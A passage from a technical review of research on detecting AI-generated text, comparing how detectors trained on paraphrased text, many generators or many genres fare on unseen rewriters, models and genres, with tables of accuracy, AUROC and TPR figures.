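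For news articles and GPT-4o, the detector trained without paraphrases classified 98% of unaltered texts correctly. Its accuracy fell to 77.0% on a test set that included texts paraphrased once, and to 66.5% when the set also included texts paraphrased twice. Adding single paraphrases to the training data raised these two figures to 94.8% and 93.2%. Adding double paraphrases as well brought no further gain (94.0% and 92.4%). A quarter of the single paraphrases was enough to raise the first figure from 77.0% to 90.8%.

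These tests used DIPPER to paraphrase both the training texts and the test texts. To see whether the protection extended to another rewriter, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 paraphrase test texts and used none of its output in training. The table shows the detectors' accuracy on these texts, in percent. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Genre | Generator | No paraphrases in training | One round | One and two rounds |
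|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4o | 62.1 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| News | Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.0 | 81.3 | 79.1 |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 63.2 | 65.2 | 62.1 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Academic | GPT-4o | 75.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 |
| Academic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

Training on DIPPER's paraphrases clearly helped against GPT-5.1 in four of the six cases. It made little difference on GPT-4o's stories and lowered accuracy on GPT-4o's academic texts by 12 points. There the paraphrases seem to have made the detector worse in general, since its accuracy on unaltered texts also fell, from 72.9% to 60.8%. The training set had only 204 human introductions, which may have been too few for the detector to learn what the paraphrases and their originals had in common.

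The accuracy figures for news also overstate how much an ordinary detector would gain. Even without paraphrases in training, the detector for GPT-4o news recognised fully AI-generated articles almost perfectly after GPT-5.1 had rewritten them, with an F1 of 0.984. Its mistakes were mostly on articles that people had written and AI had then polished or restructured. Training on paraphrases helped it tell these from untouched human articles, and F1 on the human class rose from 0.69 to 0.98. Since the team paraphrased only AI-involved texts, the detector could have achieved part of this by treating any sign of paraphrasing as a sign of AI. That is reasonable if the aim is to find all AI involvement, but DAMAGE's labelling was meant to prevent this shortcut.

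Using separate classes for different amounts of AI involvement avoids the dispute over how to label rewritten human text. EditLens, a detector from a team that includes two of DAMAGE's authors, also avoids it by scoring how heavily AI has edited a text. Zhao and colleagues compared EditLens with the four-class method, using the same underlying model and adding single paraphrases to the training data. EditLens correctly classified 80.8% of the GPT-4o news texts rewritten by GPT-5.1, compared with 87.2% for the four-class method.

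### Which alterations remain hard after training on them?

Some alterations defeat a detector even when its training set contains many examples of them. In *Modeling the Attack*, Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a relatively small pretrained model, on news texts by people and 13 generators. They altered characters, words or whole sentences in the AI texts and added the altered versions to the training set. They call this adversarial training, but it was adversarial augmentation because the set of alterations was fixed.

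They compared this detector with one that used their own method, Perturbation-Invariant Feature Engineering (PIFE). PIFE first converts a text to a standard form, for example by replacing odd characters. It then measures how much the original differs from this form, using the number of edits, the overlap in vocabulary and the similarity in meaning. The classifier receives these measurements along with the text. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, in percent.

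| Alteration | Ordinary augmentation | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Deleted characters | 84.3 | 97.6 |
| Lookalike characters | 43.5 | 92.1 |
| Synonyms | 69.6 | 91.5 |
| Inserted words | 56.1 | 94.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 51.2 | 85.4 |
| Mixed sentence-level changes | 48.8 | 82.6 |

Sai Teja and colleagues conclude that ordinary augmentation handles superficial noise but fails on rewording that preserves meaning. Paraphrases were hard to detect, but at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) detection was lowest for lookalike characters, which don't change the wording. At 5% FPR, the detector caught more of the texts with lookalike characters (74.3%) than of the paraphrases (69.5%). Small differences at 1% FPR mean little because the test set held only about 109 human texts, so one or two high-scoring ones could determine the threshold.

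PIFE did better on every alteration, but it had trained on the same kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a new one. It is also unclear why PIFE helps with paraphrasing, since converting a text to a standard form can't recover the original wording. Because the training set contained altered AI texts but no altered human ones, the classifier could learn that a large difference from the standard form means "AI". It might then wrongly flag a person's text that picked up odd characters in copying.

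Character tricks have a simpler remedy that needs no training. *Attacking Only Half the Data* removed invisible characters and replaced lookalikes with the letters they imitate before passing texts to nine existing detectors. Invisible characters then had no effect, and detection of texts with lookalikes returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Cleaning did not help with synonyms or paraphrases, because the original words were gone. Training on altered text is therefore most useful against changes in wording, which also seem hardest to protect against.

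### The RAID shared task

A competition at the COLING 2025 conference used RAID to compare detectors on unaltered and altered text. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 23 detectors from nine teams. At a 5% false positive rate, the best detector caught 99.4% of unaltered AI texts. On altered texts, entries from Pangram and Leidos tied for first at 97.7%. According to Dugan and colleagues, the best earlier scores were 94.9% on unaltered texts and 86.2% on altered ones.

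The test documents were new, but their generators, genres and alterations all appeared in the training data. The competitors also had the code that produced the alterations, so they could make as many more examples as they liked. The organisers designed the competition this way to find out whether one detector can handle a large but known set of conditions. They warn that the results don't extend to unseen generators, and they recommend testing a wide range of humanizers.

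Paraphrasing remained one of the hardest alterations to detect despite this preparation. The two winning entries caught 92.3% and 91.6% of paraphrased texts, while the average across all detectors was 60.6%. One team entered two detectors that had not been trained on RAID's texts or alterations. The better one caught 57.1% of unaltered texts and 51.4% of altered ones. It also used an unusual method, looking for changes of author within a text, so its lower scores can't be attributed to training data alone.

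Two features of the competition made high scores easier. The organisers set a separate threshold for each genre. A detector's user could do this only if they knew the genre of every text and had enough human examples of each genre. The data also contained shortcuts. For example, the instructions in AI-written recipes came as numbered lists, while those in human-written recipes never did. When Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious shortcuts, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. In their slides, they answer "Maybe?" to their own question of whether one detector can withstand many known attacks.

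DAMAGE's baseline, which supposedly had no rewritten text in its training data, scored exactly the same as Pangram's competition entry on RAID's paraphrases and synonym swaps. Pangram had retrained that entry on the RAID examples it got most wrong. If the two are the same detector, the baseline may already have trained on DIPPER's paraphrases, and comparing it with DAMAGE would understate how much training on rewritten text helps.

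### Newer rewriters

Much of this evidence depends on DIPPER, a paraphraser from 2023 that is no longer a strong attack. *Attacking Only Half the Data* found that DIPPER's paraphrases raised the AUROC of five of nine detectors. All nine caught fewer AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, but for some the drop was small. Binoculars, a training-free detector, caught 68% instead of 74%.

Rewriters built for evasion reduce detectors' performance more. *Attacking Only Half the Data* cites an experiment in which a commercial humanizer lowered Binoculars' F1 from 0.750 to 0.553, and another in which a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning cut the average TPR at 1% FPR to 0.1%. A detector that has learned to withstand DIPPER could still miss text rewritten by either tool.

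*Humanized but Still True?* tested RADAR and two training-free detectors on human-written US federal documents and rewritten versions of them. The detectors distinguished the two with AUROCs of only about 0.64 to 0.68. Jev, a general-purpose model not trained for this task, reached 0.864 but wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals at a threshold of 0.5. RADAR was trained against a single paraphraser from several years earlier, so its result is more a warning about old training data than a test of how much training on current rewriting tools would help.

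## Does training on more language models help with one the detector has never seen?

Training a detector on more generators usually helps it detect text from an unseen one, but how much it helps depends mainly on whether the training set includes a closely related generator. Some detectors trained on a closely related generator have caught more than 90% of the new generator's texts at a 1% false positive rate, while a detector trained on eleven other generators, none of them closely related to the new one, did worse than guessing.

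### Why it might help, and why it might not

Companies train their language models on much the same web pages and books, then tune them in similar ways to follow instructions. Some may also train new models on the output of existing ones. Text from different models could therefore share patterns of style, and a detector that learns these patterns should recognise them in text from a model it has never seen.

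DeepSeek-V3 may be an example. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines tested nine existing detectors on text from 11 generators, and DeepSeek-V3 was the third easiest to detect. Even Desklib, a detector released two months before DeepSeek-V3, did fairly well on it. Originality AI, which sells a rival detector, suspects that DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on the output of other companies' models.

But ordinary training doesn't favour the habits that language models share over the quirks of each one. Any pattern that separates the AI texts from the human ones lowers the training loss, and the quirks of a single generator may be the easiest patterns to find. A detector trained on ten generators could learn ten sets of quirks, which would be little use against an eleventh generator with different ones.

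In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) found that detectors work on some generators they weren't trained on but not others. They trained each detector on one generator and tested it on others, using Wikipedia articles and abstracts of scientific papers. Detectors trained on text from Cohere, a commercial generator, were about as accurate on ChatGPT as on Cohere, and those trained on ChatGPT also did well on Cohere. But detectors trained on other generators caught fewer than half of the texts from BLOOMz, an open model. The team thinks this is because BLOOMz's developers tuned it mainly on standard language-processing tasks, which makes its output unusual.

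Wang and colleagues also tested GPTZero, a commercial detector trained on a large and varied collection of texts. It detected 87.2% of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles, but no more than 7.6% of BLOOMz's texts in any of the five genres.

### From smaller models to larger ones

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, looked for generators that could substitute for one another in training detectors. They took 5,000 human texts in each of three genres (news, film reviews and Wikipedia articles) and had 13 generators continue each text from its first 20 tokens. They then trained a separate detector for each generator.

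To measure how well a detector trained on generator M works on generator N, they subtracted its accuracy on N's text from that of a detector trained on N. A difference near zero means that text from M is about as useful for training as text from N.

Detectors trained on text from a medium-sized model usually worked on a larger model from the same family. The detector trained on GPT-3 was 3.6 percentage points behind the one trained on GPT-4 on news written by GPT-4, and 1.5 points behind on reviews. On news written by LLaMA-13B, the detector trained on LLaMA-7B did slightly better than the one trained on LLaMA-13B itself. Transfer in the other direction was a little worse. The team suspects that medium-sized models leave traces similar to those of large models, but a wider range of them.

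No single detector worked on all 13 generators, so Pu, Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of covering them all. A majority vote among the separate detectors correctly classified only 50.6% of the texts in the GPT-4 news test, half of which were human-written. One detector trained on a mixture of text from all the generators correctly classified 88.2%. When the team removed the largest model of each of four families from the mixture (GPT-4, LLaMA-13B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-2 XL), accuracy on GPT-4's news fell only to 85.9%. A detector's owner can therefore save money by leaving out the most expensive models, as long as the mixture still includes smaller models from the same families.

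The survey by Wu and colleagues cites a less encouraging result from Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, who found in 2023 that text from larger models was harder to detect, especially for detectors trained on smaller models. Both findings can be true, because the gap is the difference between two detectors on the same text, and it stays small if the larger model's text is equally hard for both.

Results in *DACTYL* also suggest that larger models are harder to detect, though not always. On average, the nine existing detectors did worse on the larger model in each of five pairs from the same developer. But when Thorat and Caines trained new detectors on text from all the generators, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was harder for them to detect than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

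### Leaving out a whole family

A harder test is to leave a model's whole family out of training, so that its smaller relatives can't help the detector. *MAGE* (2023) did this with 27 generators in seven families, including OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA and OPT, and Google's FLAN-T5. The human texts came from ten sources, such as news, Reddit stories and scientific abstracts. The team built its detector on Longformer, a pretrained model for long texts. They trained it seven times, leaving out a different family each time and then testing it on that family.

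With every model family in the training set, the detector caught 98.3% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 17.2% of human ones. On families left out of the training set, it caught 89.9% on average and flagged 16.7% of human texts. AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.95. The hardest families were OpenAI's and FLAN-T5.

These are fairly good results for unseen generators, but an FPR of about 17% would be too high for most uses, and *MAGE* doesn't report the TPR at a lower one. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch little text at a low FPR. David's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reports that the training-free detector Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.88 on academic text from GPT-4o but caught 0% of it at 1% FPR.

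*MAGE* also tested the detector on unseen genres by leaving one source of text out of training at a time. The detector still caught 98.8% of AI texts but now flagged 62.0% of human ones. Its AUROC was 0.93, so it still ranked most AI texts above most human ones, and the main problem was the threshold.

To find a better threshold, the team used 0.1% of the data from the unseen genres, which was four texts for one genre. They averaged the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts left unflagged. This average rose from 68.4% to 81.8% for unseen genres, but the same adjustment raised it only from 86.6% to 87.6% for unseen generators.

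The difference makes sense because a new generator does not change the human texts, so the old threshold still suits them, whereas a new genre changes the scores of both human and AI texts. Resetting the threshold is therefore a simple remedy for a new genre, but it does little for a new generator, because the AI texts the detector misses often score like human ones.

In a final test, the team used GPT-4 and four sources of text, all new to the detector. Before the threshold adjustment, the detector caught 99.1% of GPT-4's texts and wrongly flagged 47.5% of the human ones. Afterwards it caught 84.1% and wrongly flagged 11.2%. The training set included text from three earlier OpenAI models, so this tested the detector on a new version more than on an unfamiliar family of models.

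### Successive versions of one product

A detector's owner will often have text from earlier versions of a new generator. Wang and colleagues tested how well a detector trained on such text works when the generator has changed only slightly. They trained a detector on answers that ChatGPT gave to Reddit questions in March 2023, then gave ChatGPT the same questions and prompts in September. The detector caught 99.8% of the September answers, and one trained on the September answers caught 92.0% of the March ones.

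David tested larger steps, using four OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. For each model, David trained a RoBERTa-based detector on its output and human texts from the same genres, then tested the detector on the other models from the same company. The table shows the detectors' TPR (%) at 1% FPR for the OpenAI models, averaged over ten training runs.

| Trained on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
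|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 97 | 92 | 57 | 22 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 89 | 98 | 81 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 65 | 80 | 96 | 75 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 56 | 76 | 96 | 98 |

A gap of one generation between the model used for training and the model being detected made little difference, but the detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught only 22% of texts from o4-mini. Detectors trained on newer models did better on texts from older ones, which suggests that an owner who can train on only one OpenAI model should choose a recent one.

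That advice doesn't fully hold for Anthropic's models. A detector trained on Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the four, caught 58% of texts from Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest. A detector trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught only 48% of texts from Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus was the exception, as detectors trained on any of the three Sonnet models transferred well to the other two, with TPRs between 79% and 92%. Opus and Sonnet are different product lines, so the version number may matter less than the line.

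Age doesn't fully explain the OpenAI results either. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in the same month, yet the o4-mini detector caught 96% of GPT-4.1's texts, while the GPT-4.1 detector caught 75% of o4-mini's. The amount of training data also varied, from 667 labelled texts per genre for GPT-4.1 to about 4,000 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But the GPT-3.5 detector had one of the largest training sets and still transferred worst to o4-mini, so a lack of data can't explain that failure.

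David then trained detectors on several models at once, using a larger pretrained model and a stricter FPR of 0.1%. With Anthropic's text added to OpenAI's, the average TPR on GPT-4o was 38.0%, down from 72.9%, but each average comes from only three training runs, and the combined detector's TPR ranged from 7.7% to 90.0% between them. Measured by the FPR needed to catch 90% of AI texts, the combined detector was worse on GPT-4o but better on GPT-3.5. These results are too unstable to show that adding a model family harms detection. They also don't show whether it helps with unseen models, because David tested the combined detectors only on models in their training sets.

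### Generators that someone has trained further

Anyone can make a new generator that no company has announced by downloading an open model and training it on a particular kind of human text. For *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines did this with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They trained separate copies on tweets, product reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and stories. They then gave each copy and the unmodified model the first third of a human text to complete, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training.

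The extra training made tweets, reviews and abstracts harder to detect for all nine existing detectors. It made news and essays harder to detect for six of the nine, and stories for only three. The effect is clearest in short texts, which were already hard to detect.

Thorat and Caines next trained their own detectors on the 11 ordinary generators plus some of the further-trained copies. They tested these detectors on other copies, trained on different human texts from the same genres. Their main measure is a version of AUROC that counts only the region where the FPR is at most 5% and the TPR at least 50%, on a scale from 0 to 100. The detectors scored above 90 on ordinary generators, but even the best averaged just under 75 on the new copies. One did reach 99 on news, so training on further-trained copies can work very well in some genres.

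The same detectors did extremely badly on text from *MAGE*. On a looser version of the measure, which allowed an FPR of up to 30%, the best of them scored 7.2, although it had scored 98.4 on the *DACTYL* test set. In the reverse test, the Longformer detector trained on the 27 older generators also did poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.79 on the 11 newer ones.

Training on many generators wasn't enough in either direction, but the collections also differ in genre, and most prompts in *DACTYL*, unlike those in *MAGE*, gave the generator a human text to imitate.

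### Does the number of generators matter, or their variety?

Adding a generator to a detector's training set usually adds text too, so any improvement could come from the extra text. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, avoided this by fixing the training set at 12,000 texts, drawn evenly from two, three, four or five model families in the *MAGE* collection. They then tested on two families they had left out. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT, an ordinary fine-tuned detector, and for the team's own method.

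| Detector | Unseen family | 2 families | 3 families | 4 families | 5 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | OPT | 72.8 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| BERT | FLAN-T5 | 51.2 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Pu, Cheng and colleagues | OPT | 73.1 | 73.9 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Pu, Cheng and colleagues | FLAN-T5 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 |

Training on more families of language models helped even though the amount of text stayed the same. BERT gained 5.3 points on OPT and 6.9 on FLAN-T5. Of the other three trained methods in the comparison, two gained between 4 and 11 points and the third hardly changed.

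The team concludes that the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume. This experiment can't establish that, because the volume never varied, but another of their results also suggests it. Going from five families and 12,000 texts to six families and several times as many texts raised BERT's score by only 4.0 points on OPT, to 82.1%, and 2.8 points on FLAN-T5, to 60.9%.

Every step in the table adds a new family, so the number of generators and their variety rise together. The 2023 experiments by Pu, Zhang and colleagues separate the two, although they were designed for another purpose. Two of their training mixtures had eleven generators each, excluding GPT-4, and differed in only one. The detector trained on the mixture with GPT-3 was 84.6% accurate on GPT-4's news and 93.4% on its reviews. When LLaMA-13B replaced GPT-3, accuracy fell to 42.7% and 62.8%, where guessing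 would give 50%.

So training on one closely related model helped more than training on many distantly related ones. In the same study, accuracy on LLaMA-13B's news fell much less, from 84.5% to 80.8%, when the team removed both LLaMA models from the full mixture. The remaining generators included several open models, such as GPT-J, which presumably write more like LLaMA than like GPT-4.

Tests by Pu, Cheng and colleagues that left out one family at a time show a similar pattern. They ran these tests on all 27 generators and on a set of 20, after removing models very similar to others in the set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

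| Family left out | BERT, set of 20 | BERT, set of 27 | Pu, Cheng and colleagues, set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT | 78.6 | 83.9 | 82.7 |
| LLaMA | 83.1 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| OPT | 82.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM | 92.4 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| BigScience | 96.4 | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| EleutherAI | 96.7 | 98.0 | 97.2 |

BERT was trained on six families in every row, but its accuracy on the set of 20 ranged from 60.9% to 96.7%. The family it had to detect affected its accuracy far more than anything else in the table.

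Detection of FLAN-T5's text improved most with the larger training set. The seven extra generators included two T0 models from the BigScience project. T0 and FLAN-T5 are both versions of Google's T5 that were trained further to follow instructions, so the T0 models are probably the most closely related to FLAN-T5 in the collection. The larger set also contained more text, which may account for part of the improvement.

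### Looking for habits that all generators share

Instead of collecting more generators, a detector's owner can try to get more out of the ones already in the training set. The method of Pu, Cheng and colleagues is meant to separate the signs of AI writing in general from the quirks of each generator. Training has three main parts:

1. BERT turns a text into a list of numbers, and two small networks compress this into two shorter lists. One is for deciding whether the text is AI-written, and the other is for deciding which generator wrote it.
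2. The method disturbs each list with some of the statistics of the other kind of list, taken from a different text. Two classifiers, one for each list, learn to give the right answer in spite of this.
3. The classifiers stop changing, and the networks that produce the lists adjust to them. Each list must help its own classifier and mislead the other one.

The compression in the first part follows a principle called the information bottleneck. If $x$ is the text, $y$ the correct label and $z$ the compressed list, training aims for

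$$\min\big[-I(z;y)+\beta\, I(x;z)\big]$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards a list that reveals the label. The second penalises one that keeps other details of the text, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The third part uses gradient reversal, the technique that AIDER applied to topics. Suppose the list for AI writing records how often a text repeats phrases, and the generator classifier can use this to recognise LLaMA. Ordinary training would adjust the network to make LLaMA even easier to recognise. A gradient reversal layer passes the list on unchanged but flips the sign of the adjustment that comes back, so the network learns to record less about repeated phrases. If repetition is also a good sign of AI writing in general, training on the other part of the loss favours keeping that information. In use, the detector needs only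 the list for AI writing.

The whole method reached 68.9% accuracy on FLAN-T5, compared with 60.9% for BERT, and 89.1% on OPT, compared with 82.1%. When Pu, Cheng and colleagues added the parts one at a time, the compression step gave the largest gain, 3.2 points on FLAN-T5 and 3.4 on OPT. The final step, with gradient reversal, added 2.1 and 0.8 points.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 24.2%, but that is over Fast-DetectGPT, a training-free detector, on the GLM family. Over BERT on the same family, the gain is 1.7 points. In four of the seven rows of the table above, ordinary BERT with the set of 27 did better than the new method with the set of 20. The test texts differ somewhat between the two sets, but adding similar generators seems to have helped about as much as the more complicated training.

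The method still needs varied training data because it works by comparing generators, and a pattern shared by all of them may be missing from the next one. Its lead over BERT on OPT, the unseen generator, grew from 0.3 points with two model families in the training set to 5.1 points with five. The lead shrank when the team altered OPT's text by deleting, inserting, swapping or replacing words, and average accuracy fell to 72.1%, against 67.3% for BERT.

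Another approach is to make better use of a single generator. In *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) treat "human" and "AI" as inexact labels, because some AI texts contain a lot of human-like writing. They train the detector together with a second, much simpler network called the supervisor, which classifies long texts made by joining several texts with the same label. These are easier to classify because they contain more evidence.

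Any text that the detector classifies as human becomes blank before it reaches the supervisor. If the detector makes no mistakes, the supervisor receives long AI texts in full and only blanks for long human texts, which makes its task easy. Each mistake by the detector makes that task harder, so reducing the supervisor's errors also improves the detector. The supervisor is not used after training, so detection takes no longer than before.

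In one test, the team trained detectors on essays by GPT4All, an open model, and tested them on five unseen generators. For a detector based on RADAR, the supervisor raised the average TPR at 1% FPR from 65.2% to 71.0%, with the largest gain on Claude, from 42.4% to 55.9%. The choice of detector made much more difference than the supervisor did. For ChatGPT-D, an older detector, the average rose only from 38.1% to 38.5%, and the TPR on Claude from 2.3% to 3.0%.

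Most of the generators in these experiments are now several years old, and newer papers often reuse them. *MD-ProTector* (August 2026), for example, uses generators such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and OPT-125M in its tests that leave out one model family from *MAGE*.

Pu, Cheng and colleagues tested their method on text from more recent models. Its accuracy was 68.7% on GPT-5, 71.0% on DeepSeek-R1 and 57.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.0%, 63.3% and 51.6% for BERT. On the GPT-4 texts from *MAGE*, which come from new genres, their method reached 61.8%, while the Longformer detector had averaged 75.8% across the two classes before its threshold was adjusted and 86.5% afterwards. Pu, Cheng and colleagues report no results with an adjusted threshold, so some of the errors on GPT-4 may be due to the new genres rather than the generator.

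## Does adding new genres help with genres the detector has never seen?

Adding a genre to the training set usually removes most of a detector's errors on that genre, but is much less certain to help with others. Detectors trained on nine genres have flagged most of the human texts in a tenth genre as AI-written, and combining whole datasets has not solved the problem. The best evidence that training on some genres can help with others comes from a company, Pangram Labs. It reports far fewer false flags on email, without having trained on any email, after adding human texts that its detector had misclassified instead of more texts chosen at random.

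### Nine genres in training and a tenth in the test

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine of the ten genres in MAGE, the collection with 27 generators, and tested it on the genre left out. They did this once for each genre. The training data covered all the generators, so only the genre was new.

With all ten genres in the training set, the detector caught 80.1% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. On genres left out of training, it caught 58.8% on average, ranging from 86.6% for arguments on Reddit to 27.4% for BBC news. The BBC result was this low even though the training set still contained articles from another news source.

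The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts in held-out genres at least a 95% probability of being AI-written. Of all its scores, 99.4% were either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident classifications were correct. Nearly all the errors among them were human texts classified as AI-written. Longformer made the same mistake in MAGE's own test on unseen genres, so the problem is probably not specific to RoBERTa.

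### Why AUROC hid the failure

On the held-out genres, the average AUROC was 0.934, down from 0.982 with all ten genres in training. The drop looks small because AUROC only measures how reliably AI texts score higher than human texts. If every human text scored 0.96 and every AI text scored 0.99, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag every human text. For this reason, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares detectors by their accuracy at a fixed threshold.

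TPR at 1% FPR would also be perfect in that example, because the threshold is set on human texts from the new genre. But a few human texts scoring as high as the AI texts can lower it while barely changing AUROC. AUROC was higher for stories written from prompts (0.971) than for explanations on Reddit (0.957), but the detector caught a smaller share of the AI stories (55.2%) than of the AI explanations (66.2%).

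A user could therefore expect the average of 58.8% after collecting enough human texts from the new genre to reset the threshold. A user who kept a threshold of 0.5 would catch nearly all the AI texts but wrongly accuse most of the human authors. The figures for single genres are rough, because the threshold in each test depended on the five highest-scoring of 500 human texts.

### New genres compared with new generators

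Shen and colleagues also used FAID, a dataset of academic writing that is classed as written by a person, by an AI, or by both together. They trained RoBERTa on student theses and abstracts, with AI text from four families of generators. It correctly classified 93.7% of texts similar to its training data and 92.7% of academic texts from three unseen families (Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). On essays for IELTS, an English exam, accuracy was only 72.7%, even though the training set included the same generators. When both the genre and the generators were new, accuracy was 67.7%.

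Further training on a separate set of exam essays raised the figure from 72.7% to 91.5%. Adding the missing genre worked well, but someone first had to identify it and collect labelled examples.

Baidya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their HC3 detectors on text from five unseen open models. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 on answers to HC3's own questions. On answers to questions from a second collection, DeBERTa, another fine-tuned model, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, close to guessing. But ELECTRA, trained on the same texts, scored between 0.910 and 0.968 on those questions, so the underlying model can matter as much as the training data.

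A new genre isn't always harder than a new generator. Detectors trained on six other families failed on FLAN-T5's text, as described above, and FAID's new generators may have been similar to those in the training set.

### Does combining datasets help?

Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three datasets combined and tested them on a fourth. The four datasets were MAGE, FAID, IntelLabs (peer reviews for AI conferences) and MIRAGE (which covers five genres). The table compares the AUROC of a detector trained on all three with that of the best detector trained on just one of them.

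| Dataset in the test | Trained on the same dataset | Best single other dataset | Three other datasets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Combining datasets made almost no difference on IntelLabs and MAGE and hurt performance on FAID. The gain on MIRAGE probably comes from model size. The combined detectors in the table all used the large version of RoBERTa, while the best single-dataset detector for MIRAGE used the smaller one. A combined detector of that smaller size scored 0.827.

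A detector's owner may still prefer to train on a mixture of datasets, because nobody knows which single dataset will work best on future texts. On FAID, the three single-dataset detectors scored from 0.718 to 0.920, and the detector trained on the mixture scored within that range.

The experiment is a severe test of the advice to add genres, since the datasets also differ in their generators and how they prompt them. It doesn't show what a tenth or twentieth genre adds when everything else stays the same. Neither does Shen and colleagues' MAGE experiment, because they always trained on nine genres.

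The amount of text did not predict which dataset would transfer best. MAGE contains about 437,000 texts and the MIRAGE training set only 1,000, but the MIRAGE detector had AUROCs of 0.995 on IntelLabs and 0.920 on FAID, compared with 0.931 and 0.718 for the MAGE detector. This may be because GPT-3.5 had produced each of MIRAGE's AI training texts by polishing a human one, so the two differed in little except the polishing. Even with an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID, the MIRAGE detector caught only 4.2% of the AI texts there at 1% FPR, which is another reason to be cautious about AUROC.

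### Adapting with ten texts of each kind

Shen and colleagues next tried to adapt the detector to each held-out genre using ten human and ten AI texts. Ordinary fine-tuning on so few texts can easily go wrong, so they first used meta-learning, which trains the detector to adapt quickly. They froze RoBERTa's own weights and trained only a small set of added ones, about 0.7% of the total.

In each round of meta-learning, the team trained the detector for three small steps on twenty texts from one of the nine familiar genres. They then measured its errors on other texts from that genre and adjusted the starting weights so that the same three steps would work better next time. After 2,000 rounds, they trained the detector for three steps on twenty texts from the held-out genre.

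They also combined the adapted detector with the original one. If $p_o$ is the original detector's score for a text and $p_a$ the adapted detector's, the combined score is

$$p = w\,p_o + (1-w)\,p_a, \qquad w = 2\,|p_o - 0.5|$$

The weight $w$ is near 1 when the original detector is confident and 0 when its score is 0.5, so the adapted detector counts most where the original is least confident. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, in percent, for six of the ten genres.

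| Held-out genre | Original | Adapted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit arguments | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Reddit explanations | 66.2 | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Stories from prompts | 55.2 | 73.8 | 83.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50.8 | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| Five-sentence stories | 37.4 | 44.6 | 53.2 |
| BBC news | 27.4 | 44.8 | 42.0 |
| Average of all ten | 58.8 | 62.5 | 69.0 |

Adaptation alone raised the average TPR by less than four points and lowered TPR in three genres. Combining the detectors raised the average by ten points. The combination had a higher AUROC than the original detector in all ten genres, but TPR on Reddit explanations fell from 66.2% to 63.6%. Shen and colleagues' statement that the combination improved on the original in all ten genres is therefore true of AUROC but not of TPR.

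At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the combination can't remove the false positives that the original detector scores at 0.95 or more. For these human texts, $w$ is at least 0.9, so the combined score is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, whatever the adapted detector's score, and they are still flagged. The gain comes from a better ranking among high scores, and using it requires a new threshold. Ten human texts are far too few to set one for a 1% FPR.

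Varying the number of labelled texts from 5 to 50 per class hardly mattered. The TPR stayed between 86.4% and 87.7%, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from meta-learning and not from the particular examples. But they ran this test on detectors trained on MAGE and applied to HC3, where the original detector already caught 89.6%. Adaptation alone lowered the TPR there, so the test can't show how many examples are needed when a detector is failing. (The combination did help on HC3, reaching 92.1%.)

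### Pangram's search for its own false flags

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a different way to use more human text. Both work for Pangram Labs, so they are reporting on their own company's product. They collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. Reviews made up 15 million of these and books 7 million, but only 23,000 were student writing.

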